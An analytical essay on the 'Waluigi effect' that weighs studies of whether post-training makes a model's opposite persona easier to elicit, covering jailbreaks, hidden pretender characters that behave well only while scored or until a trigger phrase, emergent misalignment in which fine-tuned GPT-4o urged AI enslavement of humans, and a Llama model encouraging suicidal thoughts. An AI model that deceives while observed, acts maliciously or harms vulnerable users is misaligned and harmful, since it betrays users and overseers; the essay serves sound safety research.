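Another commenter, who had also seen ChatGPT return to its usual manner after a jailbreak, suggested that a model's general expectations about how similar texts continue compete with evidence from the current conversation to determine its output. On this account, RLHF shifts those expectations toward the assistant, so a user needs a carefully built prompt to overcome them even temporarily. This reverses the collapse claim, because the model keeps falling back into the polite state.

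Nardo expects switches to go only one way partly because secret villains are more common than secret heroes in human writing. A commenter accepted this for ordinary text but saw no reason to expect the same of the text that a model produces and is scored on during RLHF.

### What reward does to a hidden character

The objection is strongest when it is about reward. In the noticeability commenter's account, a character loses weight in proportion to how often it misbehaves in training. Suppose that one round of training halves the weight of a character that always misbehaves, relative to one that never does. If q is the share of training replies in which a character misbehaves, then after n rounds

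relative weight = (1/2)^(q × n)

A character that misbehaves in 1 per cent of replies loses half its relative weight every 100 rounds, so about a thousandth remains after 1,000 rounds. One that misbehaves in 0.01 per cent of replies keeps 93 per cent of its relative weight over the same 1,000 rounds, and one that misbehaves only after a phrase that nobody uses in training loses none.

So training may well fail to remove a perfect pretender, as Nardo claimed, but it doesn't favour the pretender over the sincere character either.

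The shares of Luigi and Waluigi can both still grow when training removes other characters. One commenter imagined a model that is one third Luigi, one third Waluigi and one third Bowser (the openly villainous monster of the Mario games). If RLHF removes only Bowser, the other two shares each rise from a third to a half. In that sense, Nardo was right that RLHF selects for the opposite character along with the intended one.

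That doesn't make bad behaviour easier to elicit. Suppose a user finds the phrase that makes Waluigi drop the act, and that Bowser misbehaves whatever the user types. Before training, the phrase gets bad behaviour two thirds of the time, and afterwards only half the time. In general, if the openly bad, hidden and sincere characters have weights b, w and s that add up to 1, removing the openly bad ones reduces the success of the phrase by

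b × s / (w + s)

which is never negative.

The result is different if training removes characters that are useless rather than bad. A base model mostly imitates writers who would never answer the question. Suppose, using invented figures, that these writers have 98 per cent of the weight, sincere assistants 1.5 per cent and pretenders 0.5 per cent. If training removes only the useless writers, the pretenders' share rises to 25 per cent, and the phrase works fifty times as often as before.

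This is probably the best argument for the elicitation claim in a post-trained model. It requires only pretenders that were already present and never revealed themselves, without any reversal or special reinforcement. But sincere assistants also become fifty times as likely, so this is the same general gain in responsiveness that makes a model better at talking like a pirate. The argument also assumes that the ratio of perfect pretenders to sincere assistants in a base model is appreciable, and nobody has measured that ratio.

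### Can characters learn to hide?

Nardo rejected the premise of the base-model objection, writing that RLHF doesn't stop a model from being this kind of simulator. Nardo added that there are "almost definitely" deceptive characters that would get good feedback during RLHF and still be dangerous. To explain how training would strengthen these characters, Nardo relied on an analogy to a population whose survivors learn to hide.

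A commenter disagreed with this account of training, replying that a network has a single structure of beliefs rather than a set of separate characters for training to choose from. That structure may be divided (for example, 99 per cent "I'm Luigi" and 1 per cent "I'm Waluigi"), and each training step changes it slightly. The commenter added that if the steps are small, the structure shouldn't change suddenly.

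This objection does not change the arithmetic above, because adjusting the weights of one mixture gives the same numbers as selecting from a population. But it refutes the part of the analogy in which the survivors learn. A character that had no influence on the text during training never saw others punished, and it has no separate mind in which to learn from their punishment. Deception could still develop if it earned higher scores than honesty, but only by affecting the replies that people score.

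The objection also points to the characters' shared weights, which the population picture leaves out. Because of these shared weights, a penalty for open rudeness may also weaken hidden rudeness, even if the hidden character never appeared, or it may accidentally strengthen it. The outcome depends on how a particular network generalizes, so we can't determine it by reasoning about rewards alone.

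Nardo also based the RLHF claim on janus's observation of mode collapse, in which a model repeatedly gives nearly the same output. Two commenters pointed out that the models janus documented hadn't been trained with RLHF, and that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had, showed less mode collapse than its predecessor when asked for random numbers.

### Does post-training weaken imitation?

The objection has a questionable premise of its own, which is that an assistant imitates less than its base model. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* measured something close to this in seven pairs of open models, each with a version before and after post-training. The test changed one detail of a persona at a time, such as whether the person was more or less tolerant of risk, and recorded how far this moved the model between two possible answers, A and B:

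effect = log odds of A with one detail − log odds of A with the other

After training, the average size of these effects ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair. If a detail doubled the odds of answer A in a base model, an effect 4.96 times as large would multiply those odds by about 31. In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fine-tuning on example conversations strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of persona detail and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender for all three question types.

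Post-training can therefore make a model more responsive to a persona in the prompt, which counts against the view that it simply switches the simulator off. But a detail that favoured answer A before post-training usually still favoured it afterwards. These results don't test the Waluigi effect, because none of the details described a good or evil character.

A model that is better at playing characters on request can still be steadier when nobody requests one. The commenter who explained ChatGPT's recovery as a switch from a story to a conversation described how this could happen. In this account, a speaker in fiction may be secretly evil, but post-training adds a new genre, the conversation between a user and an AI assistant. The model has only one character to play in that genre, and that character often declines improper requests. A jailbreak then works by making the text look more like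 fiction than like such a conversation.

If this is right, the Waluigi effect could persist in stories after post-training but disappear from ordinary use. The objection that it applies only to base models would then be correct about how often the effect appears by default, but wrong, or at least unproven, about how often it can be elicited.

### How firmly does the assistant hold?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They told each model to play 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role that a model played well enough, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) over its replies to get the role's position in the model's internal space.

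They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The direction with the largest difference was almost the same in all three models, and ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models answered without a role, they were only 3 per cent of the way in from the consultants' end. Along the other main directions, they were at least 27 per cent of the way in.

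The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation during normal answers minus its average activation across the roles it fully played. Lu and colleagues tested this direction by adding or subtracting it while a model was writing. A small push away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on a role completely and stop describing themselves as AI. A bigger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

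The traits at the far end of the axis in the Qwen model only partly match the rude and deceitful saboteur we might expect from reversing the assistant's traits, as in Nardo's list of traits and signs. They include "subversive", which fits Nardo's rebel, but also "enigmatic" and "dramatic", which suggest a mystic, a character few developers worry about. This isn't decisive, because the axis contrasts the assistant with the average of all the other roles, and averaging over hundreds of characters would obscure a single malicious opposite.

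Post-training also appears to have put the default assistant character at one end of a range that the base model had already learned from human writing. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on replies written by the post-trained version, and found nearly identical main directions in the two. Some of this similarity may come from using the same text. But steering base models along the axis also made helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, more likely and spiritual ones less likely.

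Coding, practical questions and other well-defined tasks kept the models close to the assistant, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move them away. In one example, Llama moved further from its usual position as it talked with a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

This is better evidence for something like the collapse claim than the Sydney transcripts, since the researchers could measure the change inside the model and knew that the model had been post-trained. It also applies to assistants, not only to base models. But it fits Nardo's account poorly. Nardo's argument depends on the length of a conversation and would apply to a long debugging session as much as to a long talk about despair, but Lu and colleagues found that the subject mattered. Llama also moved gradually over many turns, whereas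 Nardo expected one revealing line to rule out the intended character at once. A model that goes along with a despairing user may only be adapting to that user, as a character in a bleak story would, and need not be a rebel who was pretending to be kind.

Lu and colleagues could often prevent the change with activation capping, which pulls a model's activations back only when they leave the normal range along the axis. They report that capping reduced harmful or bizarre replies, including replies to jailbreaks that give the model a new persona, without reducing its abilities.

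That result is hard to explain if a hidden opposite character was writing the polite replies all along, because keeping activations within their normal range would leave that character in place. The failures that capping prevented look more like departures from the assistant character than like the assistant revealing its true nature. But if a hidden character's activations stayed normal even while it misbehaved, measuring them would not reveal it and capping them would not stop it.

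Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model toward the assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there. Their results count against the strong form of the base-model objection, which holds that a well-trained assistant no longer has other characters to fall into. But they give little reason to think that the character it falls into will be the assistant's opposite.

### Data about steady assistants

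In 2023, the commenter who expected the collapse to "mostly go away" thought models turned nasty because they had read so few conversations with helpful AI assistants. GPT had to guess what such a conversation was like, and much of its evidence was fiction about people and machines. If later training data included assistants who never turned nasty and who corrected themselves after small lapses, the model would learn that assistants are a distinct kind of speaker that doesn't follow the usual dynamics of stories. The commenter warned that this might have other effects, such as making the model more self-aware, and was annoyed that the data would now also include Sydney's conversations.

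Another commenter wasn't fully convinced, arguing that evidence that a speaker has been helpful raises the weight of helpful speakers, but also of anything harmful that looks harmless most of the time. The remaining harm should then be rarer and stranger.

Some readers also proposed removing villains from the data, or removing fiction altogether. One objection was that real life contains deceivers too. The reader who proposed keeping only honest speakers worried that a model trained this way would not know that people lie, and so would be easy to manipulate. Another proposal was to mark reliable text with a special token that never occurs on the internet. A critic replied that the model might treat the token as one more claim to reliability, and so as a cue to be "sneakily wrong".

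*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested something related to several of these ideas by training models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. Another language model, guided by a written set of values called a constitution, wrote first-person comments averaging 53 tokens on about 10 per cent of the documents in the training data. It commented on every document that a classifier rated as harmful and on a similar amount of harmless text. A special token marks each comment as the assistant's voice.

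The experiment compared five ways of preparing the data:

| Version | Treatment of the training text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | No comments |
| Filtered | No learning from harmful documents |
| Early | Comments throughout pretraining |
| Late | Comments only in the last stage of pretraining |
| Both | Comments throughout, then again in the last stage |

All five models then received the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations. Minder and colleagues attacked the finished models with eight sets of jailbreaks, including plain requests, persuasive rewording, role-play and an attacking model that refined its own attempts. On average, the attacks succeeded less often against all three versions with comments than against the ordinary and filtered ones.

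This is relevant to the elicitation claim because the attacks, unlike Messenger's plain requests, included fictional personas of the kind Nardo had in mind. On average, more training toward a good character made bad behaviour harder to elicit, whereas the hypothesis predicts it would get easier. The comparison is between models with different training, not one model before and after, and an assistant that complies with a harmful request isn't quite the opposite of a good one. But it is some of the most direct evidence available, and it goes against the hypothesis.

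The pretraining experiment also gives a reason to doubt the pink-elephant argument. The comments appear at random points in the documents, so a model would often have read harmful text, then a disapproving comment, then more harmful text. If a model learned simply that disapproval goes with violations, the comments should have backfired, much as the warnings did in Enkhbayar's experiment with insecure code. But Enkhbayar's model learned to produce a warning and bad code in the same answer, while the pretraining comments were marked as a separate voice from the harmful text around them. Perhaps a model learns to associate a rule with violations only when the same speaker states the rule and breaks it.

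The timing of the comments mattered more for some tests than for others. The late version resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early version. But Minder and colleagues also gave the models kinds of moral dilemmas they hadn't been trained on. In one, an AI discovers that somebody has fabricated trial results for a life-saving drug, and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients can keep getting the drug. The early version chose the risky option, such as deception, less often than the ordinary model, while the late version did no better than the ordinary one.

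In these dilemmas, early comments outperformed late ones by about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 19 points for the larger model, which was also trained on five times as much text. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Still, if the gap keeps growing with scale, developers who add good examples only at the end of training may get an assistant that refuses harmful requests but whose priorities haven't changed much.

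Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the character the comments had established. So the 2023 commenter was right that data about well-behaved assistants helps, although the model also has to connect that data with its own role. The study didn't test the part of the prediction about long conversations, because the post-training conversations had a single turn and the main tests didn't involve keeping a friendly conversation going for hours.

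### Where the "evil" direction comes from

A well-behaved assistant may still have everything it needs to behave badly. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tracked evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor through the training of OLMo-3-7B. To find the evil direction at a given stage, they had the model continue passages about a character who intends to cause harm and passages about a harmless one. They then subtracted the average activations in the harmless passages from those in the evil ones.

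The resulting direction, called a persona vector, can be used to push the model while it writes:

new activations = old activations + c × μ × v/‖v‖

Here v is the persona vector, μ is the usual size of the activations and c is the strength of the push. A positive c makes the text more evil.

A usable evil direction appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Its effect reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, in a run of more than 5 trillion. Humour took far longer and had barely emerged by the end of the run. The earliest directions were only loosely similar to the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical. Even so, evil directions from the base model worked on the assistant after all of its post-training.

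This supports Nardo in one respect. A complicated trait like evil does seem to correspond to something simple inside the model, a direction with a sign, as *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* proposed. But the direction existed long before anyone trained the model to be good, so finding it is no evidence that post-training made the reversal easier.

Applying the same push before and after each stage of post-training comes closer to a test. The OLMo developers first fine-tuned the model on example conversations. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to prefer the better one, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

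After the example conversations, the pushes toward evil, sycophancy and humour had more effect, and the push toward impoliteness had less. A supporter of the Waluigi effect could count the result for evil as support, since the model had just been trained on good behaviour. But the push toward humour also had more effect, and nobody thinks of humour as the opposite of a helpful assistant. The only push that had less effect was the one toward impoliteness, the trait that the polite example conversations contradict most directly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the effects probably increased because such directions are easier to bring out in instruction-tuned models, which is the pirate problem again. They also tested the assistants in a chat format, so the assistants and the base model weren't tested under quite the same conditions.

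DPO then reduced the effect of the evil and sycophantic pushes, and the last stage made little further difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that post-training "only tunes its volume". The larger study of persona details fits that description for DPO. In the three model families where the stages could be compared, multiplying all the effects by one number removed 69 to 78 per cent of the error in predicting the results of DPO, but only 3 to 37 per cent for the earlier fine-tuning on examples.

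So a developer could get opposite answers from the same model by testing it after different training stages. Testing it after the example conversations alone would seem to favour the hypothesis for evil, but comparing that model with the one after DPO would seem to refute it. Ordinary users also can't push on the activations, and a model that responds strongly to a push in one direction may still be hard to move that way with a prompt.

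### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a post-trained model on bad examples can sharply change its character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 coding conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked it about other topics, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned.

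Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and this model didn't turn malicious. The code alone therefore can't explain the change, and what it implied about the assistant who wrote it also mattered. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as a mind, describes the malicious models as having a broadly coherent "evil" persona that carries over to unrelated subjects.

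This looks far more like an opposite character than most jailbreaks do. A jailbroken assistant gives harmful information to someone who wants it, while these models expressed malice without being asked to. Betley and colleagues compared them with jailbroken models and found that the two groups behaved differently.

But the malice came from training toward bad behaviour, and the hypothesis concerns what happens after training toward good behaviour. Supporting it would require showing that the bad examples worked better because the model had first been trained to be good. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same spread of bad behaviour in models without safety training, so safety training isn't necessary for it. Safety training could still make the bad behaviour easier to produce, but testing that would require comparing how many bad examples each kind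 of model needs.

The OpenAI researchers also looked for the cause inside the model by comparing its activations before and after the bad fine-tuning. They found a feature they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. This suggests that the bad character came mainly from people and villains in the pretraining text, which is consistent with the early appearance of the evil direction in OLMo-3.

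Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. If the model had fallen into a state it could hardly leave, we would expect the repair to take much more. This is only indirect evidence against the collapse claim, however, because that claim is about conversations, not retraining. The bad character may also still be easy to reach after a quick repair, as the one-word "quarantine" prompt showed in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

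### A character selected from many

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Their view falls between Nardo's and that of the critics who thought post-training would end the effect. According to Beckmann and Butlin, it is part of a wider change in how researchers think about language models. The earlier simulator theory treated the characters as passing products of role-play, while the newer view gives the assistant a special place because by default the model predicts what the assistant would do.

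This explains the two insecure-code experiments fairly well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds against the assistant being malicious start at 1,000 to 1, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a sincere one to secretly add a flaw to a user's program. Three such examples would make the odds even. If the user asks for the flaw, both kinds of assistant are about equally likely to supply it, so the same code is not evidence of malice. In real training, each example shifts the odds much less, which may be why it takes thousands of them.

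The same reasoning applies to training on good behaviour. Whenever the assistant behaves well in a situation where a malicious one might not have, the odds that it is malicious fall. The persona selection model therefore gives no general reason to expect that training toward a trait strengthens its opposite. It allows for exceptions, such as a malicious assistant that always pretends to be good, or training data that suggests something bad about the assistant even though each reply looks acceptable. Those exceptions depend on what the training data implies, so they needn't arise every time a developer trains a model toward a good trait.

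This view also only partly supports the base-model critics. If post-training selects a character from human writing, then that writing, including the ideas in it about what AI systems are like, continues to influence the assistant. The evil direction that survives in OLMo-3 fits this view. So does the finding that late comments didn't improve the choices Minder and colleagues' models made in moral dilemmas, since by that stage the models had already formed the characters that post-training would draw from. The view doesn't require the remaining characters to include an exact opposite of the selected one, or require such an opposite to be especially close.

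It is uncertain how much of this applies to the best current assistants. The models in the Assistant Axis study had at most 70 billion parameters, and those in the work on persona vectors and pretraining comments had 8 billion or fewer. GPT-4o was a leading commercial model when Betley and colleagues tested it, but OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. Minder and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 in which jailbreaks still worked on frontier models. That research shows that bad behaviour can still be elicited, but not whether post-training made it easier to elicit.

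Extrapolating from small open models is also risky. In the study of persona details, the researchers used the pattern of changes that training had caused in one model to predict the changes in another. Even after they adjusted the pattern's overall strength, it did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 attempts. Testing a frontier assistant against its own base model would give the most useful evidence, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base versions of their flagship models, so for now only the companies can run that test.

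## What observations would count against it?

One critic outlined a good experiment, in which Nardo would register predictions and then test base and fine-tuned models blind, so that whoever graded the replies wouldn't know which model wrote them. Another commenter couldn't tell how much of Nardo's case depended on story conventions and how much on the idea that a trait is easy to reverse once someone has specified it, but thought a clever experiment could separate the two. A third proposed training a model toward the opposite of the desired trait to see whether the desired trait then emerged.

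West and Aydin (2024) make a similar claim outside the forum. *The AI Alignment Paradox* argues that the better developers align a model with human values, the easier they may make it for adversaries to misalign it. Unlike Nardo's wording, this implies a gradient. If a model becomes steadily more polite during training, rudeness should become steadily easier to bring out. In later work on persona vectors by Moskvoretskii, West and colleagues, preference training weakened the effect of a push toward evil, so at least one model didn't follow the gradient at every stage. This doesn't refute the claim, because "may" allows for exceptions, but a testable version would have to rule them out.

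The table lists stricter versions of Nardo's three claims, using politeness as the trained trait. The rival explanations are noticeability (training works, and people notice the failures more), growing capability, and mere exposure to the opposite trait.

| Claim | Predicts | Forbids | Rival predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation claim | Rudeness becomes easier to elicit after training, and unrelated traits don't | Rudeness is as hard to elicit as before, or harder | Noticeability: rudeness gets harder to elicit. Capability: it gets easier, and so does everything else users request. Exposure: it gets easier only if the training data contained rudeness |
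| Collapse claim | Long conversations turn rude and stay rude | Rude conversations readily turn polite again | Noticeability: switches are rare and brief, but people share them. Capability: the model follows the user's lead in both directions. Exposure: rude text brings on rudeness, which fades when that text leaves the context window |
| RLHF claim | A character that is polite only while people are scoring it keeps its weight or gains some | RLHF weakens that character as fast as an openly rude one | Noticeability: each character weakens in proportion to how often it slips. Capability: all triggered behaviour becomes more reliable, good or bad. Exposure: hidden rudeness appears only if the data put it there |

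Two of these entries need a qualification. If rudeness becomes easier to elicit along with everything else, the result literally fits Nardo's definition but is not evidence of inversion. Nardo's account and the noticeability explanation both predict that a pretender that never slips during RLHF will survive, so only an increase in its weight would favour Nardo's account.

A researcher can test the RLHF claim by planting a pretender, which means training a model to be polite except after a rare phrase. The researcher then runs RLHF without using the phrase and tests the model with it at intervals. If the rudeness triggered by the phrase fades as fast as open rudeness does, the claim is wrong about that character. If it persists, RLHF has failed to remove a planted pretender, but this doesn't show whether pretenders arise on their own.

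### A worked experiment

The elicitation claim is the easiest to test. A tester trains three copies of a base model with public weights. The first is trained on polite conversations, and the second on conversations in which the assistant is brief, a trait with no obvious connection to politeness. The third is trained on ordinary conversations not selected for either trait. All three get the same amount of training on the same range of subjects.

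Before any training, the tester writes down what will count as rude. Insults, mockery and contempt would count, but a blunt answer or a quoted insult would not. These exclusions matter because one copy is learning to be brief, and a careless judge could mistake a short answer for a curt one. Li and colleagues did this with persona cards, which paired each bad trait with a good counterpart and listed what didn't count as the trait, such as directness or merely discussing objectionable conduct. The tester also picks an unrelated bad trait, such as confidently making up facts, and defines it the same way.

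The prompts have to work on a base model, so the tester can write passages for it to continue. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this with character descriptions, dialogue and narration. The tester should use all three forms at every stage, because an effect that comes from stories might appear only in prompts that read like stories.

The tester then measures how easily each copy produces rudeness and invented facts before training, after the example conversations, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Suppose that both elicitation rates start at 10 per cent. The table gives some possible rates at the end of training, with rudeness first and invented facts second.

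| What training did | Polite copy | Brief copy | Neutral copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brought the opposite closer | 20%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| Made the model better at following prompts | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Made the polite copy less stable in general | 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| Made rudeness easier whatever the trained trait | 20%, 10% | 20%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| Made the polite copy harder to provoke | 3%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |

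Rudeness doubles in the polite copy in four of the five rows, but only the top row supports inversion. A tester who looked at the polite copy alone would count all four as successes for Nardo. The quantity to register in advance is the specific rise:

(rudeness in polite copy − rudeness in neutral copy) − (invention in polite copy − invention in neutral copy)

This is 10 points in the top row and zero when the model has only become better at following prompts or less stable. It is also 10 points in the fourth row, so the experiment needs the brief copy. The brief and polite copies can act as controls for each other. If the hypothesis is right about traits in general, the brief copy should be easier to make long-winded but no easier to make rude, and the polite copy should be easier to make rude but no easier to make long-winded.

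A single neutral copy isn't enough, because models can differ for reasons unrelated to the effect. *A balloon effect* (2026), a study of the traces that a hidden trait leaves in a model's output, found that swapping one neutral system prompt for another made between 8 and 40 features of the output pass a common statistical test. The researchers therefore set a threshold at twice the median of the largest differences between models with no trait installed. They also compared traits with one another to find what was specific to each. A tester of the Waluigi effect could likewise train several neutral copies and measure how much their rudeness rates differ.

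Incoherent replies from the base model can also make rudeness appear to rise after training. Suppose the base model writes nonsense in 100 of its 200 replies and is rude in 20 of the others. It is rude in 10 per cent of all replies, but in 20 per cent of those that make sense. If the trained model always makes sense and is rude in 40 of 200 replies, rudeness has doubled as a share of all replies but stayed the same as a share of coherent ones. The tester should report both rates and have a separate judge rate coherence.

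To rule out exposure to rudeness as the cause, the tester removes all rudeness from the polite training data, including rude users and warnings about rudeness. This is possible when the data consists of sample conversations, but not for most preference training, which shows the model a worse reply beside a better one. If rudeness becomes easier to elicit only at the preference stage, exposure is a likely cause. *Inoculation Prompting* suggests a way to check this. The tester could repeat that stage with prompts that ask for the ruder replies, which should make the increase smaller if exposure caused it.

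### Measuring effort

The rate of rude replies to a fixed set of prompts may not show a change in how hard it is to make the model rude, so the tester also counts how many attempts an attacker needs to get a rude reply, up to a limit set in advance. For attackers who can fine-tune the model, the tester counts the rude examples needed to make it rude half the time. If the polite copy needs 200 examples and the neutral copy needs 1,000, politeness training has made rudeness easier to teach, even if no prompt brings it out.

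*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) defines a theoretical cost of reversing a model's default choice. If the model picks its usual option with probability p, the cost of bringing it to even odds is

cost = ½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

measured in nats, a unit of information. Across 20 decision scenarios, the average cost was about 0.03 nats for a Llama base model and 0.58 for its instruction-tuned version. That looks like evidence that post-training makes reversal harder, but the formula uses only the default rate. It would give the same cost for a model that holds firm under pressure and one that gives way at the first provocation, so it can't replace actual attempts.

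### How many trials does it take?

By the usual standard, an experiment should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. This requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the false alarms) and 0.84 (for the missed effects). For a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, the number of trials in each group is

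n = 2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² = 196

or about 200. With 200 prompts, the tester would expect 20 rude replies from one group and 40 from the other.

The specific rise takes more trials because it combines four rates, each with its own error. If three of them are 10 per cent and the fourth is 20 per cent, each needs about 340 trials. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10 to 12 per cent, would take about 3,800 trials per group even in the simple comparison. Registering several opposites also raises the number. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* used 98.75 per cent confidence intervals to divide the 5 per cent risk of a false positive among four comparisons. With those intervals, the simple comparison would need about 280 trials per group instead of 200.

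Two hundred replies to the same prompt don't count as 200 independent trials, because a prompt can be unusually good or bad at provoking a model. For *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers trained models on paraphrases written by a model instructed to love a certain animal. They then asked 50 questions about favourite animals and sampled 200 replies to each. The model trained for owls chose owls 3.6 percentage points more often than the control did. If all 10,000 replies per model had been independent, that gap would have been at least five standard errors. But the researchers compared the models question by question, and by that test the gap could have been chance (p = 0.131). A smaller effect for elephants, 2.6 points, was statistically significant (p = 0.002), presumably because it varied less between questions. The safest design for the politeness experiment is therefore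 200 different prompts with one reply to each.

Training results also vary by chance, so testing a single polite copy on more prompts can't make up for having trained only one. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which examines whether a model can absorb traits such as rudeness from a judge's scores, counts each matched pair of training runs as one observation. With 40 pairs, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is 2.8/√40, or 0.44 standard deviations between pairs. If the gap between a polite copy and its neutral partner has a standard deviation of 10 points across pairs, detecting an average rise of 10 points takes about 8 pairs, or 10 after correcting for the small sample.

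If both groups have a rate of 10 per cent with 200 trials each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 points. This rules out a doubling but not a rise of 3 points. Supporters should therefore state in advance the smallest rise they would consider important. A null result in one model also wouldn't show that other models lack the effect.

### Does a rude conversation turn polite again?

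Testing the collapse claim requires two switch rates. Let a be the chance that a polite chatbot turns rude at its next reply, and b the chance that a rude one turns polite. If both stay constant, the share of replies that are rude in a very long conversation approaches

a / (a + b)

If a is 1 per cent and b is 20 per cent, the chatbot ends up rude about 5 per cent of the time. If a is 1 per cent but b is only 0.1 per cent, it ends up rude 91 per cent of the time. Both chatbots turn rude equally often, so transcripts that stop soon after the switch can't distinguish them.

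The conversations therefore have to continue after the switch, with a scripted user who keeps making ordinary requests and neither provokes the chatbot nor asks it to calm down. Showing that the switch is nearly permanent takes many rude replies. If the chatbot writes 300 and none is followed by a polite one, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that b is below about 1 per cent. A few early returns to politeness would refute the claim that the switch is permanent.

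The tester should also fix the conversation lengths in advance, for example at 10, 50 and 200 replies, and record when each switch happens. If forgetting causes the collapse, the chance of a switch should stop falling once the context window is full. The tester can check this by limiting the same model to the last 10, 50 or 200 replies. Shorter windows should then produce more switches in conversations of the same length. The topics have to be the same at every length, because the Assistant Axis study found that emotional topics moved models further than coding did.

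Some commenters wondered whether the effect would work in reverse, with a character like Scrooge, who is a miser until the ghosts visit and generous afterwards. This would be a good test of Nardo's reasoning, because a secret hero can reveal himself in one line just as a secret villain can. An argument based only on pretence therefore predicts a lasting switch in both cases. If models switch permanently to villains but not to heroes, the cause is more likely to be how often each kind of character appears in their training text.

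### Changing the stories

Nardo's explanation from stories and the explanation from easy reversal make different predictions about traits with no moral weight, such as formality. If reversing a trait only takes a change of sign, training a model to write formally should make it easier to turn casual. Stories don't usually give a formal hero a casual enemy, so the story explanation predicts little or no effect. Finding the effect for politeness and honesty but not for formality would favor the story explanation, while finding it for all three would favor easy reversal.

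A more direct test is to vary the pretraining text. One version of a model is trained on ordinary text, another on text without secret villains, and a third on text in which apparent villains turn out to be friendly. All three then get the same politeness training. The story explanation predicts that this training will make rudeness easier to elicit in the first version, and that the effect will be weaker in the other two. If the effect is equally strong in all three, stories aren't the cause.

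Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this general kind in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and tested each on scenarios in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as designing its successor to be loyal to its own values. For the filtered version, they removed text about AI and hostile descriptions of intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000, which together made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. For two others, they added synthetic documents about AIs facing similar choices, including research papers, news articles and science fiction.

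| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about AIs clearly affects how a model predicts an AI will behave, and it moves those predictions toward the examples. Models trained on documents about aligned AIs made far fewer misaligned choices, even though the documents also described the option that the AI rejected and why. The pink-elephant argument might lead us to expect more misaligned choices. However, these were default choices, made without anyone trying to provoke the models. The filter also left in all the human traitors and hypocrites, who are the more obvious source of a character like the pretending Bob.

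After post-training that included safety examples, the model trained on extra text about aligned AIs made slightly more misaligned choices than before, which could be read as a Waluigi effect. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to a mismatch between the safety examples, which dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, and the test scenarios, which dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training a copy on ordinary conversations would have shown whether any post-training has this effect. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs ended up making fewer misaligned choices than the one without extra text about AIs. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, so the rival explanation, that exposure to bad behaviour makes models misbehave, isn't a simple rule either.

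Each of these models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Adding documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so a tester could probably add stories about secretly friendly villains at that stage with much less computing. Removing the stories about secret villains would still require training from the beginning.

### Which rescues are fair?

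If the politeness experiment finds that rudeness has become harder to elicit, supporters could still keep the hypothesis by narrowing it, provided the narrower version makes a testable prediction.

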